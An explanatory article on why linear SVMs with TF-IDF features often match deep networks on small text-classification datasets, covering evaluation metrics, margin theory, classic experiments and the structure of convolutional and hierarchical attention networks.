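# When Linear Baselines Match or Beat Deep Networks on Small Text Datasets, and Why Baseline Strength Matters

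## Text classification, TF-IDF and the measures used to compare models

Text classification is the automatic sorting of documents into predefined categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. The linear support vector machine (linear SVM) is a method from the 1990s that usually uses only weighted word counts. It has repeatedly tied or beaten newer and far larger neural networks at this task when labelled documents were scarce.

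*Linear Classifier* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) revisited results that another group had published in 2022. A linear SVM put 78.2% of the US Supreme Court opinions in the test set into the right category. BERT, a neural network with about 110 million parameters that Google had first trained on a large body of general text, reached 68.3%, and the best of six similar networks, which was trained on case law, reached 76.6%. On two sets of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, however, BERT was ahead of the SVM by five to seven points.

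*A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared twelve classifiers on 22 datasets. Large language models (the kind of network behind chatbots) had the top score on 21 of them after further training on each dataset. But the linear SVM scored within a point of the best model on two datasets, one of newsgroup posts and one of scientific abstracts.

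A baseline is an existing method that researchers run on the same data as a new method to compare their scores. A network trained from scratch learns to process sequences of words only from the labelled dataset, even if its word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) came from elsewhere. A pretrained model, such as BERT, learns from large amounts of other text before training on the task.

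### Labels, data splits and overfitting

In single-label classification each document gets exactly one category, while in multi-label classification it may get several or none. Most methods treat a multi-label task with 90 categories as 90 separate yes-or-no questions. Sebastiani's 2001 survey, *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, gives the example of a news story about Bill Clinton attending the funeral of the jazz trumpeter Dizzy Gillespie. One editor might file it under politics, another under jazz, and a third under both or neither. Expert indexers disagree like this fairly often, so some of the errors in any comparison of models are really disagreements about the label.

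Labelled data are documents that people have assigned to categories. Until the late 1980s, most working text classifiers used hand-written rules instead. A typical system filed a story under "wheat" if it contained both "wheat" and "farm", or both "bushels" and "export", or met another condition on its list. Learning from labelled examples removed the need to write such rules, but people still have to read and label the documents, which is a large part of why so many real datasets are small.

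Researchers split the labelled data into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set, used to choose hyperparameters (settings that the training procedure does not learn), and a test set, which gives the final score. The linear SVM looks for the flat boundary between classes with the widest margin around it, and it has one hyperparameter that matters a good deal, called C. A large C penalises every misplaced training document heavily, so the boundary shifts to fit even the unusual ones, while a small C lets the method leave a few misplaced. *Support vector machines and machine learning on documents* (Cambridge University Press, 2009) therefore presents C as a way to control overfitting. Cunha and colleagues tried ten values, from 0.125 to 8,192.

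A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in the training documents that do not hold for new ones. Choosing settings can also cause overfitting. If someone tries fifty settings on the test set and keeps the best, the reported score will overstate how well the model does on new documents. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of text classification* recommends leaving the test set alone until the method is final, then running one experiment on it and publishing the result.

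With little data, a model's score on a single test set may be high or low by chance. Cross-validation is the usual remedy. In the ten-fold version, which Cunha and colleagues used for all but their largest datasets, researchers split the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat until every part has served as the test set, and average the ten scores.

"Small" has no agreed meaning in this literature. Experiments on the cost of labelling often start at 50 or a few hundred documents. *Evaluating Text Classification*, a comparison of 11 kinds of model on 20 datasets by Reusens, Stevens and colleagues, sets the upper limit of its smallest group at 10,000. Cunha and colleagues worked mostly with collections of 5,000 to 38,128 documents and called only three collections "large", with 127,600 to 860,424 documents. A collection can also have few documents per category even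 when its total seems adequate. Cunha and colleagues' set of 13,327 Reuters news stories has 90 categories, an average of about 148 stories each. The categories also vary greatly in size. In the standard training split of the Reuters collection, the biggest has 2,877 stories and some have about ten.

### TF-IDF and n-grams

A linear classifier takes numerical input. The bag-of-words representation converts text to numbers by giving each word in the training vocabulary its own column and counting how often that word occurs in each document. It does not record word order.

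Raw counts are a poor guide because "the" would dominate every document. TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency, corrects for this. In the form that Sebastiani gives, the weight of term $t$ in document $d$ is

$$\text{tfidf}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d) \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

where tf is the number of times the term occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of training documents and df is the number of those documents that contain the term. A word in every document gets log 1, which is zero. Robertson traces the second factor to a 1972 paper by Karen Spärck Jones on document retrieval, and search engines used the weighting before text classifiers did.

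Two adjustments are common. Sublinear term frequency replaces tf with 1 + log(tf), because a word that occurs twenty times is unlikely to matter twenty times as much as a word that occurs once (Cambridge University Press, *Sublinear tf scaling*, 2008). With natural logarithms, a count of 20 becomes about 4. Length normalisation divides each of a document's weights by the square root of the sum of their squares. Every document vector then has length 1, so a long report does not outweigh a short note merely because it is longer.

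The vocabulary and document frequencies come from the training set alone. A word that appears only in the test documents has no column, so it is ignored.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so single words are unigrams and pairs are bigrams. Adding bigrams as extra columns recovers a little word order. *Feature extraction*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, gives the example of "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?" These contain the same words, so their bags of words are identical, but only the question contains the bigram "is this". N-grams of characters help with misspellings. "Words" and "wprds" have no word in common, yet they share four of their eight distinct two-character pieces, counting the spaces at either end.

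Adding longer n-grams creates more columns, each with less evidence behind it. In scikit-learn's four-sentence example, adding bigrams increases the vocabulary from 9 columns to 21. Sebastiani reported mixed results from early experiments with phrases, and cited David Lewis's explanation that phrases carry more meaning than single words but occur in fewer documents, and that many are near-synonyms. Later evidence suggests a modest benefit. When Lin and colleagues re-ran the 2022 legal comparison with only unigrams, their linear SVM scored lower on five of six datasets than the original, which also used longer n-grams, but by no more than 1.8 points.

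Even without n-grams, a TF-IDF matrix usually has more columns than documents. The newsgroup collection in Cunha and colleagues' benchmark has 18,846 posts and 97,401 columns. Each document uses only a tiny part of the vocabulary, so typically more than 99% of the entries are zero.

### Four documents worked by hand

An example corpus has two documents about sport, "the team won the match" and "the team lost", and two about finance, "the bank cut the rate" and "the bank lost". The vocabulary has eight words. "The" occurs in all four documents, so its inverse document frequency (IDF) is ln(4/4) = 0. "Team", "bank" and "lost" each occur in two, so their IDF is ln(4/2) = 0.693. The other four words each occur in one, so their IDF is ln(4/1) = 1.386.

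In the first document, the raw weights are 2 × 0 = 0 for "the", 0.693 for "team", and 1.386 each for "won" and "match". The length of this vector is √(0.48 + 1.92 + 1.92) = 2.079, and dividing by it gives 0, 0.333, 0.667 and 0.667. In the second document, "team" and "lost" each have a raw weight of 0.693. The vector's length is 0.980, so both normalized weights are 0.707. The finance documents follow the same pattern.

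| Word | IDF | "the team won the match" | "the team lost" | "the bank cut the rate" | "the bank lost" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| team | 0.693 | 0.333 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| won | 1.386 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| match | 1.386 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lost | 0.693 | 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 0.707 |
| bank | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.707 |
| cut | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| rate | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |

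In the second document, "lost" has the same weight as "team", although it occurs once in each class and so doesn't help tell them apart. TF-IDF doesn't use the labels, so the classifier has to learn which words indicate which class.

A very crude linear classifier can do this by scoring each word by its average weight in the sport documents minus its average weight in the finance documents. "Team" gets +0.520, "bank" gets −0.520, "won" and "match" get +0.333, "cut" and "rate" get −0.333, and "lost" gets 0. To classify a document, it multiplies each word's weight in the document by the word's score and adds the results. A positive total means sport. This classifies all four training documents correctly.

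The new document "the bank won" has weights of 0.447 for "bank" and 0.894 for "won", so its total is −0.233 + 0.298 = +0.065, which means sport. This mistake is a small example of overfitting. "Won" happened to occur in one sport document and no finance documents, and the IDF factor doubled its influence because the word was rare. A few more finance documents containing "won" would correct the error.

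Software differs from the textbook formula, and the differences matter at this scale. By default, scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer* computes inverse document frequency as ln((1 + N)/(1 + df)) + 1, so a word found in every document gets 1 rather than 0. With this formula, "the" has the largest weight in the first document, 0.54, compared with 0.52 for "won" and "match" and 0.41 for "team". Turning on the sublinear option, which is off by default, lowers "the" to 0.48, and "won" and "match" have the largest weights again, at 0.54.

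### Accuracy, micro-F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. It is a poor measure when a class is rare. If a category covers 1% of documents, a classifier that never assigns that category is 99% accurate but useless.

F1 measures performance on one class at a time. Precision is the share of documents the classifier assigned to the class that belong there, and recall is the share of documents belonging to the class that the classifier found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a class with ten documents counts as much as one with a thousand. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all classes and computes a single F1 from them, so large classes can dominate. In single-label tasks, micro-F1 equals accuracy. The Supreme Court percentages above are micro-F1 scores.

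Suppose a test set has 90 documents in a common class and 10 in a rare one. Model A labels everything "common". Model B correctly labels 80 of the 90 common documents and 8 of the 10 rare ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 (accuracy) | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| F1 on the common class | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| F1 on the rare class | 0 | 0.571 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.474 | 0.751 |

A leads B by two points on micro-F1 but trails it by 28 on macro-F1. Both measures are valid, and which model is better depends on the rare class. If that class is fraud, B is plainly better, but if it is a leftover category that nobody reads, A's two extra correct documents may matter more.

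Two different formulas are called macro-F1. One averages the per-class F1 scores. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that the second is never lower than the first, can exceed it by as much as 0.5, and sometimes ranks classifiers differently. Model B scores 0.751 by the first formula and 0.771 by the second, a gap as large as many published improvements. Opitz and Burst recommend the first and ask authors at least to state which they used. Even the first formula does not treat classes quite equally. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) points out that the precision of one class depends on how common the others are, so the same classifier can get a different macro-F1 on a test set with different class proportions.

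How the linear SVM compares with BERT also depends on the measure. In the 2022 legal comparison, on a multi-label collection of European Union laws, the SVM nearly matched BERT on micro-F1 (71.3 against 71.4) but trailed on macro-F1 (51.4 against 57.2), so it was doing worse on the rare categories. Lin and colleagues then adjusted the SVM's cut-off for each label separately, using only the training data. This raised its scores to 74.7 micro-F1 and 62.7 macro-F1, both above BERT's original scores.

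## Why a linear support vector machine can learn from few labelled documents

A linear SVM classifies a new document with word scores, as the crude classifier did in the four-document example. It finds those scores by solving an optimisation problem that trades the width of the gap between the classes against errors on the training documents.

### The soft-margin objective

Let $x_i$ be the TF-IDF vector of training document $i$ and $y_i$ its label, either +1 or −1. The SVM looks for a vector $w$, with one score per word, and a constant $b$ that solve

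$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot w + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ \ge\ 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

The sign of the score $w\cdot x+b$ gives the class of document $x$. Under the constraint, every training document should score at least +1 or at most −1, depending on its class. The points that score exactly +1 or −1 form two flat surfaces, one on each side of the boundary. Each lies at a distance of $1/\lVert w\rVert$ from the boundary, called the margin, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of $w$. The first term of the objective therefore favours a wide margin.

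The slack $\xi_i$ measures how far document $i$ falls short of the margin surface for its class. It is 0 for a document at or beyond that surface, between 0 and 1 for one inside the margin but on the correct side of the boundary, and above 1 for one on the wrong side. Cortes and Vapnik introduced this soft-margin version in *Support-Vector Networks* (1995). Finding the boundary with the fewest training errors is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. They minimised the total slack instead, which can be done exactly and efficiently.

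The hyperparameter $C$ sets how heavily the SVM's objective penalises slack. In the "hard-margin" case, where $C$ is very large, the SVM allows slack only if no boundary separates the classes. Dividing the objective by $Cn$ turns it into the average slack plus $\lambda\, w\cdot w$, with $\lambda = 1/(2Cn)$. The second term penalises large weights, which is a form of regularisation.

The optimal $w$ is a weighted sum of the training documents, with one class added and the other subtracted, and no document's coefficient can exceed $C$. Documents beyond the margin get a coefficient of zero, so deleting them would not move the boundary. The rest are the support vectors.

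### The boundary for the four documents

The example is small enough to solve by hand. Sport is labelled +1 and finance −1. The two classes mirror each other, so $b$ is 0, "bank" gets the opposite score to "team", and "cut" and "rate" get the opposite score to "won" and "match". "Lost" gets 0.

In the hard-margin case, "the team lost" must reach a score of 1 through "team" alone, since "lost" contributes nothing. "Team" has a weight of 0.707 in that document, so its score must be 1/0.707 = 1.414. In "the team won the match", "team" then contributes 0.333 × 1.414 = 0.471, so "won" and "match" must together contribute the other 0.529, which requires a score of 0.396 each. The length of $w$ is √(2 × 1.414² + 4 × 0.396²) = 2.151, so the margin is 0.465. All four documents lie exactly on the margin and are support vectors.

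| $C$ | Score of "team" | Score of "won" and "match" | Margin | Total for "the bank won" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.333 | 1.007 | +0.065 (sport) |
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.510 | 0.588 | +0.026 (sport) |
| 1.72 or more | 1.414 | 0.396 | 0.465 | −0.278 (finance) |

At $C$ = 0.5, every document is inside the margin and has the maximum coefficient, so the word scores equal the crude classifier's class averages and the support vector machine makes the same mistake on "the bank won". (The table uses $b$ = 0, but other values do equally well at this setting.) The mistake disappears once $C$ passes about 1.06. None of the four documents is mislabelled, so tolerating errors has no benefit here.

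### One-vs-rest for many categories

An SVM separates two classes. To handle more, the usual method, one-vs-rest, trains one SVM per category, with that category's documents labelled +1 and all others −1. If a document can have several labels, each SVM's prediction is used independently. If it must have exactly one, it gets the category with the highest score. The main alternative trains one SVM for every pair of categories, which would require 4,005 SVMs for the 90 Reuters categories.

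Rifkin and Klautau (2004), in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification*, reviewed the many proposed replacements for one-vs-rest, ran controlled experiments and concluded that it is as accurate as any other approach, provided the two-class classifiers are well tuned and regularised. One-vs-rest does create imbalanced training data. A Reuters category with ten training stories has 9,593 negative examples, and with so few positive examples an SVM may rarely assign the category. This is why adjusting the cut-off for each label helped so much on the European Union laws.

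### Joachims's argument from the properties of text

Thorsten Joachims's 1998 paper *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines* gives the classic explanation of why SVMs suit text, based on four properties of bag-of-words data.

Text has very many features. Even after Joachims removed very common words, merged words with the same stem and dropped terms that occurred fewer than three times, the Reuters training set of 9,603 stories had almost 10,000 features. Most learning methods of the time required discarding most of them before training. An SVM might not, because of a result that Vladimir Vapnik published in 1982. The result bounds the VC dimension, a standard measure of the capacity to overfit, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on $N$ features, the VC dimension is $N+1$. If the documents fit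 in a ball of radius $R$ and the boundary must keep a margin of $\gamma$, it is at most $\min(R^2/\gamma^2, N) + 1$, which does not depend on the number of features when the margin is wide enough.

Few of the words used as features are irrelevant. To test this, Joachims ranked words by how much they reveal about whether a Reuters story belongs to the "corporate acquisitions" category, then trained a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic method that treats words as independent evidence) on one band of the ranking at a time. The scores, reported in Joachims (2001), *A Statistical Learning Model of Text Classification for Support Vector Machines*, are break-even points, where precision equals recall. The classifier scored 89.6 with the top 200 words, 63.3 with words 501 to 1,000, and 47.5 with the thousands of words from rank 4,001 down, compared with 21.8 for guessing. Discarding the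 low-ranked words therefore loses information.

That experiment covered one category, and the low-ranked words could still repeat information that the top 200 provide. *Text Categorization with Many Redundant Features* (Gabrilovich and Markovitch, 2004) describes a class of tasks where they do. A few words were enough to define the categories, and keeping all the words made the SVM substantially worse. C4.5, a decision-tree method, clearly beat the SVM until most of the words were removed, after which the SVM won narrowly.

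Document vectors are sparse, and Joachims argued that this suits SVMs. He cited work by Kivinen and colleagues on algorithms that learn by adding and subtracting training examples, as the perceptron does. Their results suggest that such algorithms suit problems where many features matter but each example contains only a few of them. The theory was not about SVMs themselves, but SVMs have a similar bias.

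Most text categories are linearly separable, meaning that some flat boundary puts every training document on the correct side. Joachims found this for all 23 categories of Ohsumed, a collection of medical abstracts, and for many of the Reuters categories. When a category was not separable, the cause was often a story whose body contained only "blah blah blah" or an obvious mistake by an indexer.

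Separability is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is almost automatic when there are more columns than documents. If no training vector is a weighted sum of the others, a flat boundary exists for every possible labelling, including random ones. The four example documents have this property, so all 16 ways of labelling them are separable, but the margin is smaller when the labels cut across shared vocabulary. Splitting the documents by topic gives a margin of 0.465, and splitting them by whether they contain "lost" gives 0.504. The remaining two-against-two split groups "the team won the match" with "the bank lost", which have no words in common except "the", and its margin is 0.336.

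### The 1998 experiments

Joachims (1997), a longer report also titled *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*, compared SVMs with four established methods on both collections. Reuters had 3,299 test stories and 90 categories. Ohsumed had 10,000 abstracts each for training and testing, and 15,561 columns. Of the four methods, the Rocchio algorithm compares a document with class averages, much like the crude classifier, and k-nearest neighbours takes a vote among the most similar training documents.

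| Method | Reuters | Ohsumed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 72.0 | 57.0 |
| Rocchio | 79.9 | 56.6 |
| C4.5 decision tree | 79.4 | 50.0 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 82.3 | 59.1 |
| Linear SVM | 84.2 | 60.7 |
| SVM with curved boundaries (RBF kernel) | 86.4 | 66.0 |

The scores are break-even points pooled over all categories. Joachims tried several settings for each of the four older methods and reported each method's best result on the test set, which favours the older methods. The SVMs used every feature, and Joachims chose the RBF kernel's width using an estimate of the VC dimension, without looking at the test data.

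In the 1998 experiments, the linear SVM led k-nearest neighbours by less than two points on both collections, and most of the SVM's advantage came from curved boundaries. A footnote in the Cambridge University Press chapter attributes this to the use of hard margins. When Joachims repeated the Reuters comparison with soft margins in 2002, the linear SVM at $C$ = 1 scored 87.5 and the RBF version 86.4. A large part of the linear SVM's performance on Reuters therefore depends on allowing slack. According to the same chapter, the 1998 naive Bayes scores also appear too low, judging by other researchers' replications.

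*Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization*, by Dumais, Platt and colleagues at Microsoft Research, reported a similar score in the same year with a much smaller model. Its linear SVM used only 300 words per category and recorded only whether each word was present. The team chose the number of features and the cut-offs on a validation set. The SVM scored 87.0 over 118 Reuters categories, against 80.0 for Bayesian networks, 75.2 for naive Bayes and 61.7 for a variant of Rocchio. On the ten largest categories it scored 92.0, and decision trees came second with 88.4. Training took under two seconds per category on a 266 MHz Pentium II.

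The learned scores are easy to read. For the category "interest", the words with large positive scores included "prime" (0.70), "rate" (0.67) and "interest" (0.63), and the strongest negative word among those listed was "dlrs" (−0.71), the newswire's abbreviation for dollars. The linear SVM also scored 87.0 on Reuters with 300 words per category, which weakens the second premise. Low-ranked words carry information, but the SVM could do without nearly all of them on this dataset.

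### A statistical model of text classification

Joachims wrote in 2001 that good benchmark scores are a "brittle justification" for a learning method. He aimed to use the words in the documents to predict which tasks would be easy for an SVM.

The model sorts the vocabulary into groups, where group $i$ has $f_i$ words. Every document in the positive class contains exactly $p_i$ occurrences of words from group $i$, and every other document contains exactly $q_i$. The model doesn't specify which of the group's words occur, because documents in the same category can use very different words. Joachims found four Reuters stories about corporate acquisitions that shared only words like "the", "of" and "it".

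In an invented example, each document has 50 words, 20 of which come from a set of 100 stopwords. A positive document also has four words from one group of 200 medium-frequency words and one from another group of 200, plus nine words from one group of 3,000 rare words and one from another group of 3,000. In a negative document, the counts are reversed within each pair of groups. The remaining 15 words are equally common in both classes.

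Joachims proved that a boundary through the origin always separates such a task, with a margin $\gamma$ of at least

$$\gamma^2 \ \ge\ \frac{S_{pp}S_{qq}-S_{pq}^2}{S_{pp}+2S_{pq}+S_{qq}},\qquad S_{pp}=\sum_i\frac{p_i^2}{f_i},\quad S_{pq}=\sum_i\frac{p_iq_i}{f_i},\quad S_{qq}=\sum_i\frac{q_i^2}{f_i}.$$

When the two classes mirror each other, as in the invented example, $S_{pp}$ equals $S_{qq}$ and the right-hand side simplifies to $\tfrac14\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2/f_i$. Groups that are equally common in both classes contribute nothing to this expression, however many words they contain. In the example its value is 0.033, and about two thirds of that comes from the medium-frequency groups.

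The second factor is the length of the document vectors. By Zipf's law, the $r$-th most frequent word in a text occurs roughly $1/r$ times as often as the most frequent one. Most words in a document therefore occur only a few times, which keeps the vector short. Joachims used this to estimate $R$, the maximum length of a document vector.

The last step is an existing result about SVMs. If the classes are separable and the boundary passes through the origin, the expected error rate after training on $n$ documents is at most

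$$\frac{1}{n+1}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}\right].$$

The limit comes from leaving out one training document at a time and testing on it. At most $R^2/\gamma^2$ documents can be misclassified this way. The limit doubles if the boundary need not pass through the origin, and there is an extra term for the slack if the data are not separable.

Joachims then fitted the word groups to three real categories and compared the resulting limits with the errors of trained SVMs.

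| Category | Training documents | Limit from the model | Error on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters "earn" (company earnings) | 9,603 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| WebKB "course" (university web pages) | 3,957 | 11.2% | 4.4% |
| Ohsumed "pathology" | 10,000 | 94.5% | 23.1% |

The model ranked the three tasks correctly by difficulty. A random ordering would be right one time in six, so this is modest support for the model. Its predicted error rates range from nearly correct to useless.

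The close match on "earn" is also less impressive than it looks. Joachims measured the actual margins, and for "earn" $R^2/\gamma^2$ was 1,143. Dividing by 9,604 gives a limit of about 12%, eight times the model's figure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the measurement used TF-IDF weights and the model used raw counts. But the model also assumes that all documents have the same length and the same mix of words, whereas real collections contain atypical documents, and those determine the margin. The fitting also has a weakness because it grouped words by how unevenly they occurred in the two classes, and a word found in only one document necessarily occurs in only one class. Some of the 24,276 rare words listed as signs that a page is not about a course must therefore be there by chance.

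### More features than examples

A standard objection is that a model with 30,000 adjustable weights and 1,000 training documents can memorise the labels, so it should fail on new text.

*Text Categorization Based on Regularized Linear Classification Methods* (Zhang and Oles, 2001) explains the role of regularization using least squares, the simplest way to fit a linear classifier. With fewer documents than features, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data equally well, and most of them are useless. Adding the penalty $\lambda\, w\cdot w$ leaves exactly one solution.

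The penalty also gives a reason to expect that solution to work on new documents. Using one rare word to fit one awkward training document would take a large weight, so a vector with small weights has to spread its evidence over words that many documents share. Random labels can rarely be fitted this way, so fitting them takes long weight vectors and narrow margins. Joachims measured $R^2/\gamma^2$, which acts as an effective number of parameters, and found values between 378 and 2,082 for the ten largest Reuters categories, although the data had 27,658 columns. For five Ohsumed categories with 38,679 columns, the values ran from 2,556 to 11,614.

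If the penalty is the main reason a linear SVM can learn from few labelled documents, other linear classifiers with the same penalty should do about as well. Zhang and Oles found that they do. Logistic regression replaces the SVM's slack with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, and with regularisation its results on text were comparable. A 1995 comparison had found logistic regression disappointing, but Zhang and Oles suggested that it had left out regularisation, used an unstable fitting procedure and included too few features.

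### How loose the bounds are

The other objection, which seems fair on its face, is that the theory's guarantees are too weak to explain anything. For "pathology", the measured margin puts the limit on the error rate above 100%. For "course", the model's limit is 443/($n$+1). It guarantees nothing with fewer than 443 labelled pages, and about 885 are needed to guarantee better than a coin toss. In the four-document example, $R^2/\gamma^2$ is 4.6, which is more than the number of documents. Cortes and Vapnik had a different limit, the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. It also doesn't include the number of features. On one image-recognition problem it was as low as 3% in a space of a billion dimensions, but for the four documents it is 100%.

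Better mathematics will not remove much of this slack. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved that if every training document has a margin of at least $\gamma$ and no vector is longer than 1, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ the error rate is at most

$$c\left(\frac{\ln(e\gamma^2 n)}{\gamma^2 n}+\frac{\ln(e/\varepsilon)}{n}\right)$$

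for some constant $c$ that the proof does not specify. The number of features does not appear. Grønlund and colleagues (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, had already constructed data on which some boundary with the required margin really does err about this often. Apart from the constant, then, no guarantee that uses only the margin and the number of documents can be better. SVMs do better than the guarantee on news stories because news stories are kinder than the worst case, and the margin does not capture all of that kindness.

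The limits are still useful for comparing tasks. For any given error rate, the model's upper limits on error require about 69 times as many labelled documents for "pathology" as for "earn". Joachims also found that the limit is lower when indicative words occur often, vocabulary differs sharply between the classes, and each document contains several clues. However, a high limit does not prove that a task is hard. Joachims listed the lack of matching lower limits as an open question, and the SVM's 23.1% error on "pathology" was far below its limit.

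The direct evidence on small training sets is experimental. Dumais and colleagues trained a linear SVM on the ten largest Reuters categories, keeping all the negative examples and reducing the number of positive ones. The SVM scored 92% with all the positive examples, 89.6% with a random 10% of them, 86.2% with 5%, and 72.6% with 1%, which left most categories with fewer than five positive examples. They concluded that about 20 positive examples per category were enough for stable results. But the SVM still had thousands of negative examples in every run, so the experiment shows how well it learns a rare category from a large labelled collection. Learning from only 200 labelled documents in total is harder.

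## How convolutional and hierarchical attention networks work, and how they scored against the linear SVM

A linear SVM receives one column per word and learns a score for each. The neural networks that researchers turned to in the mid-2010s receive the words in order, each as a vector, and learn from the labelled documents which words and phrases are useful features. Two of these became standard points of comparison, a small convolutional neural network (CNN) for sentences and the hierarchical attention network (HAN) for longer documents. Yoon Kim of New York University published the CNN in 2014, and a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research published the HAN in 2016.

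Convolutional and hierarchical attention networks are no longer leading text classifiers. In *Hierarchical Convolutional Attention Networks for Text Classification*, Gao, Ramanathan and Tourassi (2018) still called hierarchical attention networks the state of the art, but by 2025 Cunha and colleagues were comparing traditional classifiers only with pretrained models.

### Kim's convolutional network

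In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) represented each word by a vector $x_i$ of $k$ = 300 numbers. In most versions, the vectors came from word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Its developers had trained it on 100 billion words of Google News.

A filter is a list of weights $w$ that covers a window of $h$ consecutive words. The network applies the filter to every window in the sentence and computes

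$$c_i = f(w\cdot x_{i:i+h-1}+b),$$

where $x_{i:i+h-1}$ stands for the $h$ word vectors joined end to end, so that $w$ has $hk$ weights, and $b$ is a constant. The function $f$ leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A high $c_i$ means that the words in the window match the pattern in $w$.

Max-pooling then keeps only the highest value, $\hat c = \max_i c_i$, so each filter produces one number regardless of sentence length. This discards information about where and how often the pattern occurred.

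Kim used 100 filters each for windows of three, four and five words. The output layer is a linear classifier on the resulting 300 numbers. It computes a score $s_j$ for each class $j$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_j = e^{s_j}/\sum_m e^{s_m}$. Training adjusts the filters, the output layer and, in some versions, the word vectors in small steps that raise the probability of the correct labels.

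Two methods limit overfitting. Dropout sets a random half of the 300 numbers to zero at each training step, so the output layer cannot rely on a particular combination of them. This improved scores by 2% to 4% in relative terms. Kim also shortened a class's weight vector whenever its length exceeded 3, which serves much the same purpose as the SVM's penalty on $w\cdot w$.

### The hierarchical attention network

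*Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang et al., 2016) describes a network that builds a vector for each sentence from its words, then a vector for the document from its sentences. The network has four parts before the output layer.

**Word encoder.** A gated recurrent unit (GRU) reads one word vector $x_t$ at a time and updates a state $h_t$, a list of 50 numbers that summarises the sentence so far:

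$$h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot\tilde h_t,\qquad \tilde h_t=\tanh\big(W_hx_t+r_t\odot(U_hh_{t-1})+b_h\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The update gate $z_t$ and the reset gate $r_t$ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current word and the previous state:

$$z_t=\sigma(W_zx_t+U_zh_{t-1}+b_z),\qquad r_t=\sigma(W_rx_t+U_rh_{t-1}+b_r).$$

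The GRU mostly keeps its old state where $z_t$ is near 0 and mostly replaces it with the new candidate $\tilde h_t$ where $z_t$ is near 1. One GRU reads the sentence forwards and another reads it backwards. Concatenating their states at word $t$ of sentence $i$ gives an annotation $h_{it}$ of 100 numbers, which reflects the words on both sides.

**Word attention.** The network compares each annotation with a context vector $u_w$, which it learns in training, and turns the results into weights that sum to 1:

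$$u_{it}=\tanh(W_wh_{it}+b_w),\qquad \alpha_{it}=\frac{\exp(u_{it}\cdot u_w)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(u_{it'}\cdot u_w)},\qquad s_i=\sum_t\alpha_{it}h_{it}.$$

The sentence vector $s_i$ is the weighted average of the annotations. Suppose that in "the team lost" the products $u_{it}\cdot u_w$ are 0, 2 and 0. Then "team" gets a weight of 0.79, and the other two words share the remaining 0.21.

**Sentence encoder and sentence attention.** Another pair of GRUs processes the sentence vectors in both directions. Another attention step, with its own context vector, then averages the results into a document vector $v$. The output layer is again linear, $p=\text{softmax}(W_cv+b_c)$.

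Because an annotation depends on the neighbouring words, the same word can have a large weight in one review and a small one in another. Yang and colleagues found that the attention weights of "good" were mostly low in one-star Yelp reviews and rose with the rating, while "bad" showed the opposite pattern. A linear SVM on single words uses the same coefficient for "good" in every document, although adding bigrams such as "not good" partly corrects for this.

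Gao and colleagues point out that HAN trains much more slowly than a CNN, because a GRU needs the state from the previous word before it can process the next one. They add that a CNN cannot find patterns longer than its window.

### Counting the parameters

Kim's CNN has 100 filters of each width, and each filter has a weight for every number in its window plus a constant. That makes 100 × (901 + 1,201 + 1,501) = 360,300 parameters. The output layer adds 301 per class. If training also adjusts the word vectors, every word in the vocabulary adds 300 more.

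HAN's recurrent and attention layers have relatively few parameters despite their complicated equations. Yang and colleagues used word vectors of 200 numbers, so each word-level GRU has 3 × (50 × 200 + 50 × 50 + 50) = 37,650 parameters. The two word-level GRUs, two sentence-level GRUs and two attention steps have 141,000 parameters in total. The output layer adds 101 per class.

For each category, a linear SVM has one weight per column and a constant. The table gives these counts for the film-review sentences Kim used and for the Reuters news stories with Joachims's 27,658 columns.

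| Model | Film reviews (18,765 words, 2 classes) | Reuters (27,658 words, 90 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM on single words | 18,766 | 2,489,310 |
| Kim's CNN, fixed word vectors | 360,902 | 387,390 |
| Kim's CNN, trained word vectors | 5,990,402 | 8,684,790 |
| HAN, fixed word vectors | 141,202 | 150,090 |
| HAN, trained word vectors | 3,894,202 | 5,681,690 |

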